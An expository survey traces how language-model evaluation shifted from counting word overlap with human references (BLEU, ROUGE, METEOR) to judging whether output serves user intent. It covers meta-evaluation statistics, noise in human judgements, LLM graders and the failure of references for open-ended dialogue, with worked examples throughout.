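# How the evaluation of language models moved from matching a reference to serving user intent

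## What is measured when a model's text is scored

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Evaluating one means scoring or ranking what it writes, so that developers can tell whether a new version improves on the old one and customers can choose between products. Human readers are the usual authority on quality, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers build automatic metrics, programs whose scores are meant to match human judgments. BLEU (2002), the best known early metric, counts the word sequences that a machine's text shares with a text a person wrote. Current models answer almost any request, and much of their evaluation now measures whether the answer gives users what they wanted.

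### Three scores for one letter

Suppose a tenant types "help me write to my landlord about the broken heating" and a model produces a letter. A program could measure how closely the letter matches one a housing adviser wrote for the same request. A reader could compare it with another model's letter and pick the better one. Or someone could check whether it did what the tenant needed: it names the fault and the date it began, asks for a repair by a certain day, keeps relations with the landlord civil and, ideally, gets the heating fixed.

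These scores can easily disagree. A letter that borrows the adviser's phrasing but omits the date will match the reference well and serve the tenant badly. A blunt four-line note may get the boiler fixed sooner than a page of polished prose, even if most raters vote for the polished page.

The adviser's letter is a reference. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) uses the word for any text that can be considered correct, for instance because a person wrote or checked it. A reference-based metric compares the model's output with one or more references, and Ito and colleagues describe the resulting similarity as a proxy for quality. The reasoning is that an output that resembles a good reference is probably good too.

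That reasoning fails when a good letter doesn't resemble the reference or when the reference is poor. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of poor references in the yearly contest for translation metrics at WMT, the main machine-translation conference. It compared languages where human judges ranked the reference translation above every machine translation with languages where they ranked it near the middle. For five simple similarity metrics, agreement with the human ranking of translation systems was 0.14 to 0.16 lower where the references were weak, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

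In reference-free evaluation, a human or machine grader works from the request and the output alone. The grader either scores one text or ranks several, and ranking two is called pairwise evaluation. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria separately from the request, the reference and the output. Without a reference, a grader could pick the better of two letters for the tenant or check whether a letter meets the tenant's needs. These tasks use different criteria, so dropping the reference does not by itself make an evaluation a better measure of whether the user got what they wanted.

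The usefulness of a reference depends on the task. Writing the letter is an open-ended task, because many letters would be acceptable, and they differ in content as well as wording. Lan and colleagues note that a handful of references cannot cover so many possible answers. In a verifiable task, a program can check the result, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key or by running generated code against unit tests, which are small programs that check the code's behaviour. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) counts translation as non-verifiable, even though translators have supplied references for decades, because translation quality remains a matter of judgement. Verifiable tasks have become especially important for reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

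### What the tenant wants

User intent is what the user wants from the exchange, including what the request leaves unsaid. It can be divided into three layers. When a tenant asks a model for a letter to their landlord about heating, the literal instruction is to write that letter. The unstated requirements are those the tenant would complain about if the letter didn't meet them, such as no invented facts, a sensible length, and a tone the tenant could plausibly have written in. The purpose is presumably to get a warm flat, though it could be to create a paper trail for a rent reduction.

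Developers draw similar distinctions. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) separates explicit from implicit intentions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, distinguishes a user's immediate desires, background standards and final goals. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want the argument rewritten. A programmer who asks for one bug to be fixed wants the whole program to run, so the model should mention other bugs it notices. Anthropic's categories do not exactly match the three layers here, because Anthropic counts a sensible reading of the request as part of the immediate desire.

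Each layer is harder to observe than the one above it. The instruction is in the prompt, and a program can check parts of it, such as whether there is a letter and whether it mentions heating. The unstated requirements appear nowhere in the text, so a grader has to reconstruct them from convention and guesses about the tenant, and two graders will guess differently. The tenant may only discover a requirement on reading a letter that violates it. Evidence about the purpose arrives after the conversation, if at all, and depends on things the model does not control. A landlord can ignore an excellent letter, or he may have ordered the new part the day before the letter came.

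*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) treats intent as a latent variable, one that shapes the prompt but is never observed in the data. In the paper's example, a hurried traveller at an airport might ask for a faster way to Terminal B or how to reach the gate for flight 718. The two questions share almost no words but express the same need. The tenant's case shows the reverse difficulty, since the same sentence can come from a person who wants a repair or from one preparing a legal claim.

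Kunievsky and Evans also point out that a good answer is weak evidence of understanding, because the prompt may resemble requests in the training data that usually received that kind of answer. Their formal definition is therefore based on how a model's answers change when the wording varies but the purpose stays fixed, and when the purpose changes. Most scores in common use measure only the quality of the letter, not whether the model understood what the tenant wanted.

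### Testing the metric

A metric needs testing too, and researchers call this meta-evaluation. They collect a set of outputs, have people score them, run the metric on the same outputs and compare the two columns of numbers. Several measures of agreement are in use:

- Pearson's r divides the covariance of the metric scores m and the human scores h by the product of their standard deviations: r = cov(m, h) / (s_m · s_h). It runs from −1 to 1 and rewards a straight-line relation. A single very bad system can inflate it.
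- Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ look only at order. Without ties, Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both columns put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.
- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the metric and the people pick the same winner. A refinement called soft pairwise accuracy, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) explains, also takes into account how confident each side is in its pick.
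- For labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", kappa statistics correct for luck: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If two graders agree on 80% of letters and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.6.

A metric's high correlation with human judgement may not hold on other tasks or data. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed how metrics from BLEU to language models used as graders had been validated. Nearly every metric was introduced with a good correlation, but each was tested on its own task and dataset, often with a different measure of agreement, so the figures cannot be used to rank the metrics. Later checks often disagreed. For example, one team found that the single-word version of ROUGE, a family of overlap scores for summaries, tracked human judgement worst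 of all the variants, while another team using different data found that it did best. Oliva and colleagues also cite work in which overlap metrics reliably identified bad systems but struggled to separate middling outputs from good ones, a weakness that matters more once most systems are good.

A further limit follows from the layers of intent. Agreement with human judges validates a metric only on the question the judges answered, with the information they had. Judges who compare two letters to a landlord don't see the flat, and usually they have never met the tenant. A metric could reproduce their votes perfectly and still give no information about whether the tenant's heating was repaired.

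### Ranking systems and ranking single outputs

Humans and metrics usually score one output at a time. To compare two models, evaluators average each model's scores over a test set, which makes a metric's random errors matter less. If a metric misjudges each output by a random 20 points, its average over 400 outputs will typically be off by about one point (20 divided by the square root of 400). Averaging does not reduce a systematic error, but if the error affects both models equally, it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

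A metric can therefore be strong at one level and weak at the other. In the 2025 WMT contest, Lavie and colleagues had general-purpose language models grade translations. Across the 14 language pairs with references, GPT-4.1 shared first place at ranking translation systems but came 18th at ranking different translations of the same passage. YiSi-1, an older metric that compares numerical representations of the words in the output and reference, came fourth on systems and first on single translations. The contest measures agreement differently at each level, so only the ranks can be compared across levels. This result is weak grounds for a general rule about language models as graders. It differs from the results of recent years, the source texts were longer and harder than before, and Lavie and colleagues say they do not yet have a good explanation.

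Whether a metric needs to be right about averages or about individual texts depends on its use. A company choosing between two models needs the metric to rank their average scores correctly. A service that wants to catch a bad letter before the tenant sends it needs the metric to score that letter correctly. A developer who trains a model on scores for individual answers also needs those individual scores to be right.

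*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) treats quality as the average of infinitely many human judgements. By that definition, a panel of human judges gives unbiased but noisy scores, while an automatic metric gives steadier scores that are biased. The paper compares 1,324 pairs of translation systems from the WMT contests of 2016 to 2019 and simulates repeated evaluations by resampling the data. BLEU disagreed with the human verdict on which system was better in 14.1% of cases, and bias accounted for 12.7 of those percentage points. A repeated human evaluation disagreed with the first in 6.5% of cases.

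Those human evaluations drew on well over a thousand judgements per system. With only a few judgements, or with two systems of nearly equal quality, noise can cause more error in the human evaluation than bias causes in the metric, and some metrics then identify the better system more often than the human panel does. Wei and Jia mention a case from the 2020 contest where the human evaluation contradicted most of the metrics, and a second round of human checking supported the metrics.

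### When the judges disagree with each other

Noise in the human scores also limits how well any metric can be shown to perform. A metric that always returned a system's true quality would still disagree with a human panel whenever the panel erred by chance, which happened in just under 5% of pairs in Wei and Jia's simulation. The limit is much lower for single outputs.

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, estimated human performance by scoring panels of annotators as if they were metrics. They treated the judgments of one experienced panel as correct and scored other panels on how well they agreed with it. On English–German translations from 2020, a second panel using the same detailed protocol scored 96 out of 100 at ranking systems and 59 at ordering translations of the same sentence. The two measures again differ, but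 59 is the score that careful human annotators reached on the second task, so we cannot tell from this test whether a metric that also scores 59 is mediocre or superb.

On some later test sets, metrics ranked above human evaluators. For English–German in 2023, the best metric scored 62.5 on single translations. Two human panels scored about 58, using the same protocol as the panel whose ratings served as truth. Proietti and colleagues give good reasons not to call this human parity. The metric may have matched the habits of the annotators on that reference panel. The measure also favours finely graded scores over the coarser ones people give. And on a 2024 test set, a metric that used only the translation and not the original text did at least as well as a human panel, which suggests that the translations differed mostly in fluency and that the test was too easy.

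The same pattern appears when a language model does the grading. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 generated images against a written explanation of what each should show. The average κ between two of them was 0.53. The automatic judge's κ was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person and 0.73 with their majority verdict, which was higher than the κ between any two people. On these figures, the judge was at least as useful as a fifth annotator would have been.

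Averages like these can overstate how well a model judges, however. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared Claude 3 Sonnet with human judges on a task where five people had each decided whether one sentence follows from another. Over the whole set, chance-corrected agreement was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between the model and the human majority. On the most disputed 16% of items, the people barely agreed beyond chance (0.04), so the model's 0.37 looked impressive. On the 58% where all five people gave the same answer, the model reached only 0.83 and contradicted the unanimous answer about one time in nine.

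When two people disagree about an item, a third label cannot agree with them less than they agree with each other, even if it comes from a coin toss. Contested items therefore make an automatic judge look better relative to people, while its mistakes show up on the items where people agree. A claim that the judge performs "within the human range" means little unless results for the two kinds of items are reported separately.

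Gao and colleagues take a more practical line: stop asking whether a metric can replace people and ask how much of their work it can save. People score a small sample of outputs from two systems, and the metric scores those and a much larger set. The estimated difference in quality is then

λ · (average metric difference on the large set) + average over the small sample of (human difference − λ · metric difference).

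The metric's bias is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels on average for any fixed weight λ. When the large set is much bigger than the sample and λ is well chosen, the method reduces the number of human judgements needed by a fraction of roughly r², where r is the correlation between the metric's differences and the human differences on the same inputs. A correlation of 0.63 reduces the number by about 40%, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by 9%. The method still estimates the average verdict of human raters, so it does not correct any bias the raters have.

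## 2002 to 2015: scoring by overlap with a human reference

### Human judges before BLEU

In the early 1990s the US research agency ARPA funded three machine-translation projects and wanted to know whether they were making progress. Its evaluators first asked professional translators to grade the output much as the government grades human translators. According to *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994), the evaluators gave this up because few experts could spare a week or more, those who came struggled to reach a consensus, and the machines made so many unfamiliar errors that the evaluators had to change the grading scale.

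The replacement relied on people who spoke only English. To judge adequacy, they decided how much of the information in each short fragment of a professional translation appeared in the machine's version. To judge fluency, they read the machine's version alone and decided whether each sentence was good English. They also answered six multiple-choice comprehension questions about each passage. In January 1994, 30 people made an average of 769 judgments each in a single day.

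The three measures could rank the same system very differently. Among the systems that translated Japanese, LINGSTAT had the highest comprehension score (0.509 out of 1) and the lowest scores for both fluency (0.114) and adequacy (0.147).

By 2002 the procedure had settled on two five-point scales, fluency and adequacy. In the *Linguistic Data Annotation Specification* (2002), from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) at the University of Pennsylvania, fluency runs from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English", and adequacy from "None" to "All" of the meaning in a reference translation. The specification calls the reference a proxy for the original text, which the judges did not need to be able to read. It tells them to spend no more than 30 seconds on a segment, usually a sentence, and strongly discourages pondering. At 30 seconds each, rating a fifth of the 13,148 translated segments would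 take a judge about 22 hours.

### Task success and user satisfaction

Researchers who built spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone timetable services, had already tried comparing each response with a prepared reference answer and counting the matches. This caused problems because a caller can find the right train through many different conversations, and the reference answers fit only one way of conducting them. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed in *PARADISE* to score the result of the conversation and the burden on the user instead.

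In their method, the experimenter gives each test user a scenario, for example to find an evening train from Turin to Milan. The task becomes a short table of facts that the user and the system must exchange: departure city, arrival city, part of the day, departure time. Comparing the facts exchanged with the correct ones, over many conversations, gives a κ for task success, corrected for chance like the κ used for agreement between graders. The experimenter also records costs, such as the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings, and asks users how satisfied they were. The overall score is

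Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ),

where the cᵢ are the costs and N converts each quantity to standard deviations from its mean. A linear regression chooses the weights α and wᵢ that best predict the users' satisfaction ratings.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for two timetable services. Service A asks the caller to confirm each item with a yes or no, while service B includes the confirmation in its next question. A has higher task success (an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66) but needs 27 repair utterances per conversation against B's 10. The regression gives repairs a weight of 0.78 and task success only 0.40, so B scores higher overall. The weights could differ with real users, and Walker and colleagues warn against applying them to other tasks without testing.

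This is much closer to measuring user intent than anything else in this section. It was possible because the experimenter had assigned the goal, so nobody needed to infer it. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the table of facts still gives a slow train the same credit as an express.

### How BLEU works

Developers of translation systems needed to evaluate them constantly and could not afford human judges each time. *Machine Translation Evaluation* (Papineni, 2002) offered IBM's new metric, BLEU, as a cheap substitute.

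People judging a translation's adequacy already used the reference as a proxy for the source text. BLEU also used similarity to the reference as a proxy for the judge's opinion. Papineni knew that correct translations differ in their words and word order and that no single one is the gold standard, so BLEU can use several references at once.

BLEU counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. It starts from precision, the share of n-grams in the machine's translation (the candidate) that also occur in a reference. A bad translation can score high on plain precision. In the original BLEU paper's example, the candidate is "the the the the the the the" and the references are "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". All seven words of the candidate occur in a reference, so its single-word precision is 7/7.

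BLEU prevents this by clipping. A candidate gets credit for an n-gram at most as many times as the n-gram occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice in the first reference, so the precision drops to 2/7. For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the counts before dividing:

pₙ = (clipped n-gram matches in all candidate sentences) / (all n-grams in the candidate sentences).

The usual version of BLEU calculates p₁ to p₄. Single-word matches mostly show whether the translation has the right content, and longer matches show whether it reads like good English. Precision falls steeply as n grows, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single words. BLEU instead uses the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four precisions.

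Precision has another weakness, which is that a candidate can raise it by leaving out everything uncertain. The natural remedy is recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains. But with several references recall is awkward: one translator writes "postponed" and another "deferred", and a good translation should use one of the two words, not both. BLEU therefore penalises short output directly. Let c be the total length of the candidate sentences and r the total length of the references, taking for each sentence the reference closest in length to the candidate. The brevity penalty is

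BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r,

and the full score is

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4).

The result lies between 0 and 1, though papers often multiply it by 100.

### A worked example

Suppose the only reference is "The meeting was postponed until Friday" and the candidate is "The meeting was postponed until Monday". The candidate matches the reference on 5 of its 6 words, 4 of its 5 two-word sequences, 3 of its 4 three-word sequences and 2 of its 3 four-word sequences. The product of these fractions, 5/6 · 4/5 · 3/4 · 2/3, is 1/3. The sentences are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty, and the score is the fourth root of 1/3, about 0.76.

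"They moved the meeting to Friday" shares three words with the reference ("the", "meeting" and "Friday") and one two-word run ("the meeting"). No three-word run matches, so p₃ is 0, which makes the whole product 0. The sentence scores 0 even though it would bring people to the meeting on the right day, while the sentence that would make them miss it scores 0.76.

The metric also penalizes omissions lightly. Every word sequence in "The meeting was postponed" appears in the reference, so all four precisions are 1. The sentence has four words and the reference has six, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 6/4), and the score is 0.61 even though the date is missing.

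This is a somewhat unfair use of BLEU, which was designed for whole test sets. On a test set, BLEU pools the counts from hundreds of sentences into the same four fractions, so one sentence without a matching three-word run does not reduce the total to zero. People who want BLEU scores for single sentences usually add a small amount to the zero counts, which is called smoothing. More references would also help, if one of them contained "moved". Pooling doesn't change which kinds of errors BLEU penalizes most, however, and a wrong date still counts as one wrong word.

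### Testing BLEU against human judges

The original BLEU paper tested the metric on five English versions of the same Chinese news stories, three from commercial translation systems and two from human translators. Ten native English speakers rated the translations for readability alone, and ten native Chinese speakers who knew English also rated them. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

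These numbers helped make BLEU famous, but they rest on only five data points. The human translators scored 0.19 and 0.26 on BLEU and the machines between 0.05 and 0.09, so much of the correlation comes from the gap between people and the machines of 2002, which were easy to tell apart. The judges behind the higher figure also did not check whether the translations were accurate. And a BLEU score is not a percentage of perfection, since a competent human translator scored 0.26.

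*Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM, 2002) compared BLEU with human judgment on translations from Arabic, French and Spanish as well as Chinese. Papineni reports a correlation of 0.98 for Arabic, again with human and machine translations mixed together.

### ROUGE

Summarisation had the same cost problem. At the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large evaluation of automatic summaries, even a simple manual assessment would take over 3,000 hours, according to Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*. Lin's package adapts BLEU's idea to summaries and reverses the division:

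ROUGE-N = (matching n-grams) / (n-grams in the reference summaries).

ROUGE divides by the number of n-grams in the reference, so it measures recall. Recall suits summaries, where the main worry is that something important is missing. A very long summary would score well by including everything, but the DUC tasks limited this problem by setting target lengths.

ROUGE-L drops the requirement that matching words be adjacent. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of the LCS divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is the same length divided by the number of words in the candidate. ROUGE-L combines the two, but in the DUC evaluations Lin weighted recall so heavily that only recall counted.

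In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares only one two-word sequence with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L separates them, giving the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. That order is right, but 0.5 seems high for a summary that reverses who killed whom.

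Lin tested 17 variants of ROUGE on three years of DUC data. For 100-word summaries of single documents in 2002, every variant had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the human scores. Correlations were lower for 100-word summaries of several documents. On the 2003 set, ROUGE-L's correlation was only about 0.5. On the 2001 set, removing common words such as "the" before counting raised ROUGE-1's correlation from 0.48 to 0.86. For ten-word summaries, the correlation was 0.96 for ROUGE-1 but only 0.75 for ROUGE-2. Researchers therefore had to choose a variant to suit the task. Lin suggests that small samples may explain some of the instability, since most of the multi-document tests had about 30 summaries per system.

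ROUGE's good results came from checking it against DUC judges who were themselves measuring overlap with a reference. The judges went through one human-written summary unit by unit and estimated how much of its content the machine's summary covered. They did not rate how useful the machine's summary was to a reader. A correlation of 0.99 therefore shows that counting words can replace the judges' estimates of coverage, but Lin's experiments could not show whether coverage was the right thing to measure.

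### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix specific faults in BLEU for translation. They thought the brevity penalty was a poor substitute for recall, and they wanted to measure word order directly instead of through long n-grams. They also objected to BLEU's geometric mean, because a zero for any one n-gram length makes a sentence's score meaningless.

METEOR pairs up individual words in the candidate and the reference, each word with at most one partner. It first pairs identical words, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms listed in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. Where several pairings are possible, it picks the one with the fewest crossings between the two sentences. From the pairs it calculates precision P and recall R and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

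Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P).

To account for word order, METEOR groups the paired words into chunks, runs that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences. Many small chunks mean scrambled text:

Penalty = 0.5 · (chunks / paired words)³,

Score = Fmean · (1 − Penalty).

With several references, METEOR scores the candidate against each and keeps the best result.

The table shows how much these repairs help with the sentences about the meeting. It adds one more candidate, "They deferred the meeting until Friday", which benefits from METEOR's synonym matching because WordNet groups "defer" with "postpone". The ROUGE columns give recall.

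| Candidate | BLEU | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting was postponed until Monday | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The meeting was postponed | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| They deferred the meeting until Friday | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| They moved the meeting to Friday | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Of the four metrics, only METEOR ranks the complete paraphrase with "deferred" above the message with no date. BLEU is the only one that gives a correct paraphrase a score of zero. But all four rank the message with the wrong day first, because nothing in their scoring identifies "Friday" as the word that matters.

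On real data, METEOR correlated with human scores of whole systems substantially better than BLEU did. Banerjee and Lavie compared metrics on seven Chinese-to-English systems, using 920 sentences with four references each. BLEU's correlation with the human scores was 0.817, well below the figures from IBM's tests, and METEOR's was 0.964. Most of the gain came from recall, the share of reference words that the candidate matched, which alone had a correlation of 0.941. Seven systems is a small sample, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

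For single sentences, METEOR's average correlation with human scores was only 0.33 for Chinese and 0.35 for Arabic. Matching stems and synonyms as well as identical words had raised the Arabic figure slightly, from 0.31. Noise in the human scores partly explained the low correlations. After a group at MITRE, a US research organisation, normalised those scores, the correlations rose to 0.37 for Chinese and 0.40 for Arabic, still too weak to rely on for any particular sentence.

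### The case for counting words

These metrics were a large advance for the people who used them, even though a well-chosen sentence, like the one in the meeting example, can make them look silly. Once somebody had paid for the references, scoring another system cost almost nothing. A developer could change one component and know within hours whether the score had moved, while a human panel would have needed days and a budget. Developers could therefore measure small improvements that no one would have convened a panel for.

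The scores are also repeatable. The same output and references always give the same score, provided everyone splits the text into words in the same way. In practice, laboratories often didn't, which made some published BLEU scores impossible to compare. Repeatability made the scores hard to dispute, because a team that lost a contest could criticize the metric but couldn't attribute the result to tired judges or to the winner having more lenient ones.

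Overlap metrics often ranked systems correctly when the output had to stay close to a source. In a news report, for example, the names, numbers and events are fixed, so two competent translations will share many words. The systems of the time also differed in obvious ways, such as how many words they mistranslated or put in the wrong order, and each error prevents several n-grams from matching the reference. The metrics unfairly penalise good paraphrases, but this has little effect on the ranking when two systems paraphrase about equally often. Otherwise, the more literal system gains an unfair advantage.

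In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter concludes that they justify using BLEU for diagnostic evaluation of translation systems, its original purpose, but not for judging individual texts, testing scientific hypotheses or evaluating anything other than translation.

Researchers kept using BLEU despite those limits because it was convenient. According to *Macro-Average* (2021), it was still the most widely used metric for scoring translation systems over whole test sets in 2021, although newer metrics agreed better with human judges. Developers later revived it as a training reward. Researchers also applied BLEU to chatbots, whose replies have no source text to stay close to, but it failed there.

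## 2006 to 2021: why references failed on open-ended text

An open request has many good answers, but a reference-based metric compares a model's answer with only one or a few of them. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem. It is mild in translation, because the source text fixes the content, but two good replies in a conversation may have nothing in common. Even so, some of the early evidence against BLEU came from translation, the task it was built for.

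### Doubts about BLEU in translation

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) argued that machine translation researchers relied too heavily on BLEU. Conference papers routinely cited higher BLEU scores as evidence of better translation without showing any translations.

Part of their case is a piece of counting. A machine had translated a sentence about a prisoner who "appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". BLEU checks word order only by matching runs of words. Anyone can therefore cut the sentence at each point where a two-word run fails to match the references, shuffle the pieces, and keep every match. A sentence of k words with b matching two-word runs falls into k − b pieces, which gives

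(k − b)! orderings that score at least as well as the original.

Here k is 18 (counting punctuation marks as words) and b is 10, so there are (k − b)! = 8! = 40,320 orderings. One of them begins "which will he was". For some sentences from a leading system, the number of orderings exceeded 10⁷³.

No real system shuffles its output like this, so the argument proves only that a higher BLEU score doesn't guarantee a better translation. The practical evidence came from a 2005 contest run by NIST, the US standards institute. Human judges ranked one Arabic-to-English entry first of seven, but BLEU ranked it sixth. In the reference translation of one sentence, an Iranian minister boycotts a conference after Jordan's king accuses Iran of "meddling". The entry used "will not attend" and "interfering" instead, and the judges gave it fours and fives out of five. A system that BLEU ranked second matched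 slightly more of the reference's words, but it left out the boycott and muddled the accusation, and the judges gave it twos and threes.

BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in adequacy scores across seven translation entries (R² = 0.14), but for 87% once Callison-Burch and colleagues removed one entry. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six came from statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and developers had tuned most of those systems to BLEU.

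Seven entries and one outlier are thin evidence, so the three researchers ran a second test. They compared Systran, a commercial rule-based translator, with two statistical systems. They had trained one of these on so little text that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran.

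Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems that work alike, but advised against using it to compare systems with very different strategies. This is a problem for evaluating chatbots, because two sensible chatbots may choose different strategies at nearly every message.

### Film night

Chatbot researchers mostly ignored the warning. They lacked the assigned goals and satisfaction ratings that PARADISE used, but they had millions of recorded conversations, so they scored a model's reply by how closely it matched the one a person had given. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), Liu, Lowe and colleagues tested whether those scores agreed with human judgments.

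In their opening example, a speaker asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a film. In the reference reply, the speaker hates the idea and wants to do something active. The model's reply accepts and mentions that the film about Turing is out. Both replies are reasonable, but they share no words, so the model's BLEU score is 0. METEOR's synonym lists would not help, because the replies differ in meaning. The reference also depends on the speaker's dislike of films, which appears nowhere in the conversation, so a model could match it only by luck.

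For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a forum where people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five possible replies: a random line from elsewhere in the data, two that retrieval models had picked from existing replies, one that a neural network had generated, and one that a human annotator had written. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest.

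The table gives Spearman correlations with the average human rating. BLEU-2 counts single words and pairs, and BLEU-4 is the usual version.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

No metric had a statistically significant correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu. On Twitter, BLEU-4's correlation of 0.34 makes the metric look better than it was. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth. The others were ranked by tiny differences that came from smoothing, which let matches of single words and pairs affect the score. BLEU-2 also depended heavily on punctuation and common words such as "the". When Liu and colleagues removed them, its correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20.

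These are correlations for single outputs, where METEOR was weak in translation as well, so the Twitter figures alone don't prove that conversation is harder to score. The Ubuntu figures are much worse. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain them, because the two halves of the panel agreed almost perfectly once each half had averaged its scores, though individual raters agreed less (median κ of about 0.55). The test was also easier in one respect, since a metric could have achieved some correlation just by giving the random line a low score.

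The study used only 100 replies per dataset, so each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.2 either way. It could have missed a weak relation on Ubuntu, but not a strong one.

Liu and colleagues also show how such a metric could mislead a careful researcher. On the Ubuntu dataset, one retrieval model scored 0.650 by the word-vector average and a simpler one scored 0.571, with margins of error of 0.003. The score had no detectable relation to what people thought of the replies, so even a gap this clear was not evidence that the first model's replies were better.

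### Five separate faults

Low correlations can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The film-night reply is a valid answer that the metric misses. The same thing can happen when a reply means the same as the reference. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a Twitter user has just had a question about a stadium's size answered. The reference thanks the other person at some length, while the candidate briefly says that the answer makes sense and thanks them. People rated the candidate highly, but it did not score highly on the metrics.

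Overlap metrics also treat serious and trivial errors alike, as they did with the wrong day in the meeting example. Callison-Burch and colleagues add that replacing a word that appears in none of the references with another such word, however absurd, does not lower a translation's BLEU score.

Bland answers score well because they contain the words that most references contain. Suppose a reply is scored by single-word precision against one of ten equally likely references. A specific reply that matches one reference completely scores 1 against it and perhaps 0.1 against each of the others, through words like "I" and "to", so its expected score is 0.19. A vague reply made up almost entirely of such words might share 30% of them with every reference, for an expected score of 0.3. Because the vague reply scores higher, a developer who tunes a chatbot to this metric will make its replies duller.

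Length also affects the score. On Twitter, replies within about six words of the reference's length averaged 0.17 on BLEU-1, which counts only single words, while the others averaged 0.10. The human ratings for the two groups were 2.66 and 2.57, a difference that could easily be chance. A model could therefore raise its score by aiming for the typical length, without helping the reader.

Reference-based metrics are also weak at scoring single outputs. Lin's high correlations between ROUGE and human ratings came from averaging over many summaries by each system. On single chat replies, Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.12 and 0.05, neither of which they could distinguish from zero. Averaging would not remove the bonus for blandness, because a bland model gets it on every reply.

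Finally, the reference may be bad. In the Twitter and Ubuntu data, it was whatever somebody typed next, and nobody had checked whether it was helpful. Professional references are better but can still be flawed. Human raters later preferred some models' summaries to the reference summaries, and even unit tests sometimes reject correct code. A metric that measures similarity perfectly will still penalise a model for improving on a poor reference.

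### Adding more references

The obvious remedy when a reference misses valid answers is to collect more references, as BLEU's designers had intended. But Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) note that researchers very often scored single sentences against one reference, and that major contests such as WMT supplied only one.

How much would extra references help? Suppose the acceptable answers to a request fall into N equally common kinds, and that each reference writer and the model choose among them independently. The chance that none of k references is of the same kind as the model's answer is

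(1 − 1/N)ᵏ.

If a sentence has two equally likely translations, there is a 6% chance that none of four references matches the one a model produces. For a message with 50 equally likely kinds of good reply, that chance rises to 92%, and reducing it to 10% takes 114 references. Real answers don't divide into kinds of equal size, but the calculation shows why a method that works for translation becomes impractical for conversation.

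Experiments with chatbots were discouraging as well. Liu and colleagues describe deltaBLEU, a variant of BLEU that uses several reference replies and human ratings of their quality. It correlated weakly to moderately with human judgement on Twitter, while ordinary BLEU did not correlate strongly even with the additional references. Rating the references by hand is also often too expensive. Another group had automatically gathered 15 extra references for each message by retrieving replies from elsewhere in the data. This is cheaper, but a reply that suited one conversation may be wrong in another.

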